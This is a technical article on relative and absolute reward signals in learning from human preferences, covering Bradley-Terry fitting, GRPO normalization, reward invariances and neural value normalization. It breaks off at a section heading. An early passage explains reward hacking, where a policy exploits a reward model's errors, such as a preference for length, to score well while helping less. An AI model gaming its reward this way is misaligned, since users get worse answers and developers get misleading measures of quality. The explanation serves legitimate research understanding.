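# Relative and absolute reward signals in learning from human preferences

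## What makes a reward relative or absolute?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for training AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for what they want. The standard example is a helpful answer. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the classic version in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions by training it on examples. They then collect judgments of its answers and fit a second model to those judgments. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the second model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that established this recipe, used 33,000 prompts (user requests) for the second step and 31,000 for the third.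 Leading developers now run many more rounds and add rewards for qualities that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

The second model is the *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. The language model being trained is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to choose actions. For a language model, this rule is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

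A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and training searches hard for high scores, including the undeserved ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives length as an example. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model may pick up length as a sign of quality, and the policy then produces needlessly long answers that score well and help less. This is *reward hacking*: the measured reward rises through its own errors while the intended quality stagnates or falls. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, a charge that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, the policy $\pi$ then maximizes

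$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model learned its scores.

Many training algorithms do not use the raw reward in their updates. They use the *advantage*, which is how much better an answer did than one would expect from the current policy on that prompt:

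$$A(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')].$$

An answer with a reward of 7 has an advantage of +5 if the policy averages 2 on the prompt, so training encourages it, but an advantage of −1 if the policy averages 8, so training discourages it.

### Scales and invariances

Whether the 7 means anything by itself is a question about measurement scales, which Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, values run from 1 to 10, and the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, the differences are also meaningful, but the zero is a convention. Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit, and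 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. On a ratio scale, such as kelvins or metres, zero means none of the quantity, and only the unit can be changed. Stevens later reserved "absolute" for scales that allow no change at all, such as counts and probabilities.

An absolute reward need not meet that standard, but its zero and unit must mean the same thing for every prompt, judge and set of alternatives. Celsius would qualify because its zero, though arbitrary, is the same everywhere. Thermometers zeroed separately in different rooms would not. You could use one to find which corner of its room is warmer, and by how many degrees, but you couldn't compare rooms by their readings. The unit may not be constant either. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, according to the encyclopedia, nothing guarantees that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

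Stevens's test applies to rewards almost unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider objects that can be computed from a reward function, such as a set of preferences or an optimal policy, and ask which changes to the rewards leave each object the same. These changes are the object's invariances. If the object is a source of data, no amount of that data can reveal such a change, and if it is a use of the reward, the change does not affect the result. If $f(R)$ is the data that a reward function $R$ produces and $g(R)$ is the result of using it, the data are good enough for that use when $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$, meaning that any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result in use.

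Discussions of relative reward often fail to distinguish between several invariances. *Shift invariance* means that adding the same constant to all rewards changes nothing. *Per-prompt shift invariance* is stronger, because the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. *Scale invariance* means that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes nothing.

Training with a KL penalty shows that these come apart. Zhao derives the policy that maximizes the objective above:

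$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor. This factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to one, so per-prompt shifts leave the optimal policy unchanged. The policy does depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which moves the policy further from its starting point.

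### Two prompts

Suppose that prompt A has two answers worth 8 and 7, on a ten-point scale that holds for all prompts, and that prompt B has two answers worth 2 and 1. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Because that difference is 1 for both prompts, judges choose the better answer about 73 percent of the time in each case. A reward model that outputs 8 and 7 for A and 2 and 1 for B fits these comparisons perfectly, but so does one that outputs 8 and 7 for A and 12 and 11 for B. An absolute signal would also show that both answers to B are poor.

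This doesn't matter for choosing the better answer to each prompt or, by the formula above, for training a policy to the optimum under a KL penalty. It does matter if a developer wants to keep the best two of the four answers as training examples for another model. The first reward model selects both answers to A, with an average worth of 7.5, while the second selects both answers to B, with an average worth of 1.5. It also matters if a system must decide whether any of its answers to B is fit to show. Lambert observes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the answers may be wrong.

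Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, ran a realistic version of this selection. They took 378 prompts with four answers each from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they selected the 30 percent of all the answers that the model scored highest. These answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the reward model's average score on twelve other answers to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt the same but lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

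Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, which leave the constant for each prompt free, yet the two largest losses were among those three. Their raw scores had therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, even though the training objective never required it. A network must still output some number, and in this case the number tracked quality to a degree, but nothing in the comparisons guarantees this.

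### Scale-invariant and context-relative

A *context-relative* reward depends on the other answers or experiences with which a person or algorithm compares an answer. A scale-invariant signal must also take its unit from other rewards if it is to preserve more than a reward's sign, even though a score that does not depend on the choice of unit sounds more objective. If a signal is computed from one reward alone and must stay the same when that reward is multiplied by any positive number, then rewards of 1, 7 and 8 must all produce the same signal, because each is a positive multiple of the others. The signal can therefore distinguish only whether a reward is positive, negative or zero.

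Those other rewards could come from a large fixed dataset. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, they come from the answers that the policy has just written to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change the result. For example, rewards of 8 and 7 become +1 and −1, as do rewards of 80 and 70 and the 2 and 1 of prompt B. The result is also context-relative, because it depends on the other answers in the group. If a third answer worth 1 joins the answers worth 8 and 7, the mean drops to 5.33, the standard deviation rises to 3.09, and the answer worth 7 goes from −1 to +0.54. Training now makes that answer more probable instead of less, although the answer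 itself hasn't changed. In groups of two, as Vojnovic and Yun show, the result depends only on the sign of the gap between the rewards, so 8 and 1 become +1 and −1, just as 8 and 7 do.

The table shows that these properties can combine in many ways. Each cell shows whether the change in the column heading can alter the signal.

| Signal | One constant added to all rewards | A different constant for each prompt | All rewards multiplied by a positive number | Different other answers in the group |
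|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Whether the reward is above zero | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reward minus the average of a fixed dataset | no | yes | yes | no |
| Reward minus that of a stored answer to the same prompt | no | no | yes | no |
| Reward minus the group's average | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread | no | no | no | yes |

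### Where a signal becomes relative

A reward signal can become relative at four stages between the person and the trained policy, and whether it is relative at one stage does not determine whether it is relative at the others.

A reward can become relative in the judge's mind, before anyone records a judgment. Fitting a single number to preferences relies on a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximizing one utility function. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* objects that real annotators satisfy essentially none of these axioms; for example, their preferences drift during labeling and depend on context and framing.

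The question put to the judge can also make a reward relative or absolute. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call feedback absolute when it concerns a single target, such as a score for one answer, and relative when it concerns several, such as a ranking. They concede that someone who judges items one after another may be judging each against the last, which would make all such feedback relative. A question about a single item can therefore still receive a relative answer. Their taxonomy counts feedback as relative only when it explicitly contrasts targets in an immediate shared context.

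The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes pointwise reward models, which score each answer independently, from pairwise ones, which take two answers and pick the better. A pointwise model's scores are still relative if it learned from comparisons. Zhao proves that adding any constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a single score is not an absolute measurement. Developers can also discard information that the judges supplied. In some early projects, annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that the developers reduced the marks to a choice between two answers before training the reward model.

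The training algorithm comes last, and it can make any reward relative, even one that was absolute before training. For example, whether a program passes its tests is one of the most absolute rewards available, but GRPO compares each program's reward with those of the other programs sampled for the same prompt.

Losses at these stages accumulate. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits its invariances, so later processing cannot recover a zero point that the comparisons never fixed, though new data can. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched reward models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to the average human rating of its answers. Among the larger models, the one without the term ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1 percent against 75.3), but the one with the term selected answers rated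 0.12 points higher across prompts.

### Fixed and moving reference points

A relative reward needs something to be relative to, its reference point, and this may stay put or move. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a fixed one: an AI judge compares the policy's answer with a stored high-quality answer to the same question. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the reference point moves. There an answer's reward can be its average preference score against the other answers in its group,

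$$R(x,y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(y_i,y_j\mid x),$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and $s$ says how strongly the judge favours the first answer over the second. As the policy improves, so does the competition. The advantage has a moving reference point by definition, since it measures each answer against the current policy's average. (The reference policy in the KL penalty is a different thing: it anchors the policy's probabilities, and the reward does not depend on it.)

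Suppose the policy's typical answer improves from 2 to 7 during training. Measured against a stored answer worth 5, its reward rises from −3 to +2. Measured against the policy's own average, its reward is zero at both the start and the end, so the signal doesn't show the improvement. But once the policy beats the stored answer every time, a judge who reports only the winner gives every answer the same verdict, and training can no longer distinguish good answers from better ones.

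Some rewards fall between relative and absolute. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) groups training data by people's preferences and normalizes each reward by the historical mean and standard deviation for its preference group, instead of by the answers sampled at that moment. This reference point presumably shifts as more rewards are recorded, but one batch of unusually good or bad answers should barely affect it.

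## What can comparisons between answers reveal about how good they are?

The Bradley-Terry model, with which developers turn judges' choices between answers into rewards, is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formalization of 1952, and statisticians have since applied it to sports, psychology and voting. Its formula for the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

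$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training looks for the rewards that make the judges' actual choices most probable. If $y_i^+$ is the answer that the judge chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the one that the judge rejected, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

### Each prompt has its own zero

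Take any function $f$ of the prompt alone and define new rewards $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)+f(x)-r(x,y_2)-f(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so $f(x)$ cancels, and the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same. This is the constant that mattered when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected answers across prompts.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, which relies on this cancellation. It writes the reward in terms of the policy, which brings in a term $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers to the prompt. That sum is infeasible to compute for a language model, but it depends only on the prompt, so the term drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

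The missing zero comes from comparing only answers to the same prompt, not from using comparisons. As Fang and colleagues explain, comparisons fix all scores up to a single constant if a chain of them connects all the items. Two tennis players who have never played each other, for example, still get comparable scores through common opponents. Answers to different prompts have no such connection, so each prompt has its own constant. If judges also compared answers across prompts, and these comparisons connected all the prompts, one constant would remain for the whole dataset.

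Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents that act in sequences of steps. Noisy comparisons between whole sequences, including ones that begin in different situations, determine the sequences' total rewards up to one shared constant. If judges can also compare part of a sequence with an empty one, whose reward is zero by definition, this determines the constant too. Comparing a language model's answers with an outside option of known value could likewise determine the constant in their rewards.

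### The unit is a unit of noise

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between two answers equals the log odds of the choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of judges who prefer the first answer. A gap of 1 means that 73 percent of judges prefer the first answer, as in the two-prompt example. A gap of 2 means about 88 percent do, and a gap of 3 about 95 percent.

The reward values inferred from comparisons depend on a convention about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one, in which random noise blurs the difference in quality between two answers. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale $s$, the probability of preferring the first answer is $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/s)$. Bradley-Terry sets $s=1$, so it measures reward in units of the noise scale. Suppose careful judges prefer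 an answer 88 percent of the time, and hurried judges, with twice the noise, prefer it 73 percent of the time. For the same two answers, Bradley-Terry gives a reward gap of 2 from the careful judges' choices and 1 from the hurried judges' choices.

The standard model also assumes that all annotators are equally noisy. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes variants that estimate each annotator's reliability along with the scores and give unreliable annotators less weight. The overall scale of the scores is arbitrary in these variants too.

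A judge's mistakes are informative if they are more common on close pairs, because their frequency then reveals the size of the gap between two answers. A judge who never errs picks the better answer every time, however small the gap, and so reveals only the order. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise determine more about the reward than noiseless ones do, but they warn that the result relies heavily on this exact form of noise and on unlimited data. The size of the gaps matters when a policy's answers vary in quality. For example, one policy might usually write excellent answers but occasionally write terrible ones, while another is always mediocre. Knowing only that excellent beats mediocre and mediocre beats terrible doesn't tell a developer which policy to prefer.

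### Agreement and strength

Suppose 90 of 100 judges prefer one answer to another. The fitted gap between them is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The gap is the same whether the 90 judges like the formatting a little better or think the other answer could kill someone, because it depends only on how many judges prefer each answer.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a similar pair of cases. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. Bradley-Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important, which is a problem when training must trade off quality on one prompt against quality on another. In the paper's illustration, one model fixes a critical medical error, worth 100 units, while a rival makes improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts.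 The rival wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm restricted to such wins and losses can always find the best available model. Choosing between models requires a unit of value that holds across prompts. It doesn't require a known zero point for each prompt, since adding a constant to all answers to a prompt raises every model's total equally.

Their remedy was to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five labelers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone. Rewards fitted to the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92 percent less squared error than rewards fitted to choices. This test favours the rewards fitted to amounts, since amounts are what it asks both to predict. The result is good evidence that differences in reward inferred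 from choices predict stated amounts poorly. It is weaker evidence that the amounts measure strength of preference correctly, especially as nobody had to pay. Each amount also describes only the difference between two answers, so the amounts give rewards a unit but no zero point.

A 90 percent split also doesn't show who disagrees. Each judge might pick the first answer nine times in ten, or nine judges in ten might always pick it and the tenth never. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences among judges, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Fang and colleagues, however, describe a result that with two groups of judges and at least five items, the choice probabilities for all the pairs do identify the mix, except in special cases. For five answers to one prompt, that means estimating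 ten preference rates.

### One judgment per pair

Preference datasets seldom show, even for one pair of answers, how often people prefer one to the other. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, these datasets typically include only one comparison of any two answers, and a single choice cannot show whether the preference rate is 55 percent or 99 percent.

The training loss doesn't determine how much better one answer is, either. For a single comparison with a fitted gap $d$ in favour of the chosen answer, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, which is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third only once. The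 first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and the fit then places it infinitely far above the third. It loses with probability 0.27, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward then chooses the third option, despite its true reward of 0.

Fang and colleagues recount that Ford found the general condition for a finite fit in 1957. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. This condition fails if an answer wins all its comparisons, and it always fails for a prompt with only one comparison.

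Real reward models nonetheless output finite numbers, because the choices are not the only influence on training. Training often includes a penalty on large values. With a penalty of $0.05\,d^2$, a single comparison yields a gap $d$ of about 1.6, which corresponds to a predicted preference rate of 84 percent. With a penalty of $0.005\,d^2$, the gap is about 3.4 and the rate is 97 percent. Stopping the training early also limits the gaps. Zhu and colleagues instead gradually replace the all-or-nothing labels with the reward model's own predicted probabilities, so that rare comparisons have less influence.

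A more informative restraint is that a neural network gives similar answers similar scores. If answers that cite a source beat otherwise similar answers 73 percent of the time across thousands of prompts, the network can learn a score gap of about 1 for citations, even if no judge saw the same pair twice. How accurately these gaps reflect strength of preference depends on how well the network groups cases. A network that treats a misspelled word and a wrong dose as the same kind of error will give them the same gap.

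Large gaps in reward are hard to measure even when the comparison is repeated. Telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 requires working out whether the worse answer wins one comparison in 149 or one in 404. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves a related result, that when rewards are linear in an answer's features, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

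### Pairs built from the best of N

Developers often build comparisons by sampling $N$ answers to a prompt and pairing the best, as the chosen answer, with either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs when a perfectly reliable judge picks the best answer. The chosen answer is then always the better one, so the loss again favours ever larger gaps between the two answers' scores.

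To obtain a finite target, they study a variant that draws the rejected answer independently, so that it sometimes beats the chosen one. The fitted reward is then

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution from which the candidates come and $c(x)$ is the familiar free constant. The ranking of the answers is correct. The gaps are another matter. If each individual answer is rare, the ratio is close to $N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the share of candidates that are no better than $y$. Between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the gap is therefore $(N-1)\ln(0.9/0.5)$, which is about 0.6 for $N=2$, 1.8 for $N=4$ and 8.8 for $N=16$. How much better the first answer really is does not enter the formula. The gap depends on the developer's choice of $N$ and on how many of the model's other answers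 fall between the two, which makes it context-relative in a way that the finished reward model's scores do not disclose.

Wider gaps between answers make their order easier to learn from few examples, but a larger $N$ also concentrates the data on extreme answers and leaves the middling ones poorly covered. In an experiment with prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, though the smaller $N$ needed half as many generated answers. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10 percent. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers to the candidate pool made the reward model more accurate, while adding high-scoring ones made it much less accurate. The researchers' explanation is that mediocre candidates fall between the harmful answers and the acceptable ones, and so widen the gap that the test measures.

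### When no reward fits the choices

The discussion so far has assumed that the Bradley-Terry model is true, or nearly true. It cannot be true if preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time, and judges see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50 percent win rate for every pair.

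Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that in general the fit converges to the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preference rates was 2.8 percentage points when the model held and 6.6 when it did not. More data had brought the rewards close to the values they converge to in both cases, but in the second case those values could not reproduce the preferences. Because of the weighting, two developers with identical judges can get different rewards just by asking about different pairs.

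The distortion can even reverse a ranking on which every majority is right. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models judges with limited attention by writing the log odds of a choice as

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the judge would find after full deliberation, $\beta$ is the attention that the difference receives, and $\eta$ is a bias, for instance towards the answer shown first. A choice rate near 50 percent can then mean that two answers are close in value, or that a large difference is hidden and $\beta$ is small. A subtly misleading answer belongs to the hidden kind. Choices alone reveal only the sum $\ell$, so no amount of them can separate the two cases.

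In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B 60 percent of the time. They also prefer A to C only 60 percent of the time, because C's faults are hard to see next to A. Those faults are obvious next to B, so judges prefer B to C 88 percent of the time. If each pair appears equally often, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and B wins 64 percent. Bradley-Terry must match these totals, and its ranking here agrees with the Borda count, which orders options by their total wins. With C's score set to zero, A scores about 0.98 and B about 1.11, so the second-best answer ranks first even though most judges prefer A to B.

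It is less clear how large such effects are in practice. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, for cycles that no single score per model could reproduce. Cycles made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average ($p=0.008$). The misfit amounted to only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win ($p=0.06$). Xing acknowledges that pooling different voters and prompts could also produce the cycles. A single score per model may therefore still be useful, although the votes are good evidence that it is not a perfect fit.

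### Strength from other signals

How quickly people choose may help show the size of a preference if the choice itself does not. Xing also analysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task in which the experimenter knows the true difference. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

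Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, turn this kind of signal into a training method. Response times from different people are hard to compare, because some people are simply slow, so the method first sorts the comparisons into groups within which the signal should be consistent, such as all those by one annotator. Within a group it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, on the assumption that quick choices reflect strong preferences. At the bottom of the list it adds an anchor with a strength of zero. The reward model then learns to reproduce the list. The probability that a comparison with reward gap $d_j$ comes first is

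$$\frac{e^{d_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{d_k}},$$

where the 1 belongs to the anchor, and the same rule applies to the remaining comparisons until only the anchor is left. For a group with one comparison this reduces to $e^d/(1+e^d)=\sigma(d)$, the Bradley-Terry formula. The anchor stands for a difference of zero between two answers, not for an answer worth zero, so each prompt's constant remains free.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the standard method with 61 to 83 percent of the data. But when Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers, the resulting reward models performed poorly. The researchers suspect that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to fill in ratings and justifications. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear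 raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the standard method's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

Unlike the other two signals, however, agreement does not distinguish a strong preference from a slight one that everybody shares. The gain probably came from restoring some of the choice frequencies that a single judgment per pair leaves out, which required four judgments per pair.

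## Does the brain represent value relative to the other options?

In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has the same value to a judge whatever other answers are available. The model therefore satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle from economics which says that the relative preference between two options does not depend on which other options are present. Neuroscientists have found cells in monkeys that seem to work differently, because their activity reflects an option's value relative to the alternatives. Researchers still disagree about whether this changes what people choose, and in which direction.

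### Divisive normalization

The leading account of these cells comes from research on vision. A cell in the visual cortex fires when a pattern it responds to appears in its part of the visual field. When several patterns appear there together, the cell's response is typically close to the average of its responses to each pattern alone, rather than their sum, as Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023) explain in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*. A cell that fires 40 times a second for one pattern and 10 times for another would fire about 25 times a second for both. *Divisive normalization*, which researchers first proposed for the visual cortex of cats, accounts for this averaging. According to *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex*, a cell's response is its excitatory input divided by a factor that represents the activity of a pool of nearby cells.

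The same idea applies to value if the inputs are the values of the options. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, write the encoded value of option $i$ as

$$R_i=\frac{k\,v_i}{\sigma+w\sum_j v_j},$$

where $v_i$ is the option's actual value, $k$ sets the overall level of activity and $w$ sets how heavily the options in the context count. The saturation constant $\sigma$ determines how soon the response levels off. A single option's response rises towards a ceiling of $k/w$ and is halfway there when its value is $\sigma/w$. Without the constant, a single option would always produce the ceiling response, whether it was a peanut or a feast.

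The constant $\sigma$ also determines whether the formula is scale-invariant. With $\sigma=0$ and $k$ and $w$ set to 1, options worth 55, 50 and 18 produce the same responses as options worth 110, 100 and 36. The formula is not shift-invariant, because adding 10 to each of the original values shrinks the gap between the best two responses from 0.041 to 0.033. Bradley-Terry is shift-invariant but not scale-invariant. Divisive normalization depends on a real zero, such as no juice or no money, so its inputs lie on what Stevens called a ratio scale.

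If $\sigma$ is positive, the responses also depend on the scale of the values, so they retain absolute information. With $\sigma=50$, the responses to values of 55, 50 and 18 sum to 0.71, and doubling the values raises the sum to 0.83. Someone who knew $\sigma$ could use the sum to calculate the total value of the options, and then the value of each, as precisely as the noise in the responses allowed. GRPO's normalized scores always sum to zero, so the original rewards can't be recovered from them this way.

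In the review *Adaptive neural coding*, Louie, Glimcher and Webb (2015) use the efficient coding hypothesis, which Barlow proposed for the senses, to explain why a brain would encode value relative to the other options. Spikes (the electrical pulses that cells fire) use energy, cells are noisy and their firing rates have a maximum, so a sensory system should devote its limited range to the inputs it is likely to receive. Suppose that a cell fires at most 20 times a second and its rate represents every value up to that of a $500,000 house on one linear scale. A $15 dinner and a $30 dinner would then differ by 0.0006 spikes per second, too little for downstream cells to detect. Rescaling to the options at hand makes the difference detectable, but the same firing rate then stands for different values on different occasions.

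### Evidence from single neurons

The clearest recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the monkey brain that helps direct the eyes. Each cell there responds to targets in one region of space. In *Reward-value based gain control*, Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011) offered monkeys several targets at once, each with its own reward for looking at it. When the reward for a cell's own target stayed the same and the other targets became more valuable, the cell fired less. Divisive normalization described the firing rates better than either the difference in value between targets or each target's simple share of the total value. A simple share is the divisive normalization formula without its constant, so the recordings support the version with the constant, which preserves some absolute information.

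Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, studied a frontal region more closely associated with judging what rewards are worth. Two monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of water and a 50 percent chance of another amount, with pie charts showing the amounts. Of 101 neurons, 48 fired more as the value of one option rose and less as the value of the other rose, in at least one of three periods of the trial. Across the three periods, these neurons provided 81 relative signals to model. Divisive normalization fitted the signals better than a difference in value, a simple share or range normalization, and it explained 40 percent of the variation in average responses.

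In other trials, called forced choices, the monkeys saw the same charts, but a coloured dot marked the option that would be rewarded. The relative signals were weaker in these trials. The formula fitted poorly, with some estimates of $\sigma$ below zero, although it still did better than the three rivals. The signals were stronger in the first 12 free-choice trials than in the last 12 forced ones. Some of the difference between forced and free choice may be an artefact, because the researchers had selected the 81 signals for their behaviour during free choice. If the rest is real, these cells normalize more strongly when the animal has to compare options.

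Louie, Glimcher and Webb report that orbitofrontal cells in monkeys appear to be unaffected by the other options in the current choice but adjust to the range of recent rewards. Their responses rise more steeply with reward when that range is narrow. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* describes the neural evidence for divisive normalization in the brain's valuation system as scant, but allows that parietal cortex may show it.

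People's brains also seem to rescale value. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) scanned 14 people for more than 900 trials each as they chose between a sum of money and either a single item or a bundle of two. Participants would pay about $3.30 for an average item and $5 to $6 for an average bundle, so $4 was high for an item and low for a bundle. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, another valuation area, tracked the value of an item or bundle relative to others of its kind more closely than its value in dollars. Because items and bundles appeared in random order, the rescaling must have happened from one trial to the next.

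Adapting to past rewards requires a denominator with a memory. Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, build one by connecting a fast circuit to a slow one. In the fast circuit, each option has an excitatory cell with activity $R_i$ and an inhibitory cell with activity $G_i$:

$$\tau\frac{dR_i}{dt}=-R_i+\frac{V_i}{1+G_i},\qquad \tau\frac{dG_i}{dt}=-G_i+\sum_j\omega_{ij}R_j+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}S_j.$$

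Here $V_i$ is the option's value, $\tau$ sets the speed of the circuit, $\omega$ and $\alpha$ are connection strengths, and $S_j$ is activity from the slow circuit, which has the same structure but a much larger $\tau$. For a single option worth 20, with the connection strengths set to 1, the excitatory cell settles where $R=20/(1+R)$ while the slow circuit is silent, which gives $R=4$. Once the slow circuit has also reached 4, the cell settles where $R=20/(5+R)$, at about 2.6. The history of rewards has reduced the response to the same reward.

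Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on two monkeys choosing between amounts of two juices. Every block of trials included the same test choices, mixed with other trials whose rewards had the same average but varied a little in some blocks and a lot in others. Both monkeys responded more sharply to differences in value when rewards varied less ($p=0.012$ and $p=0.036$), as efficient coding predicts. The amounts of the two juices that they treated as equally good did not change, so context affected how well they told values apart but not how much they valued one juice relative to the other.

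### What a third option should do

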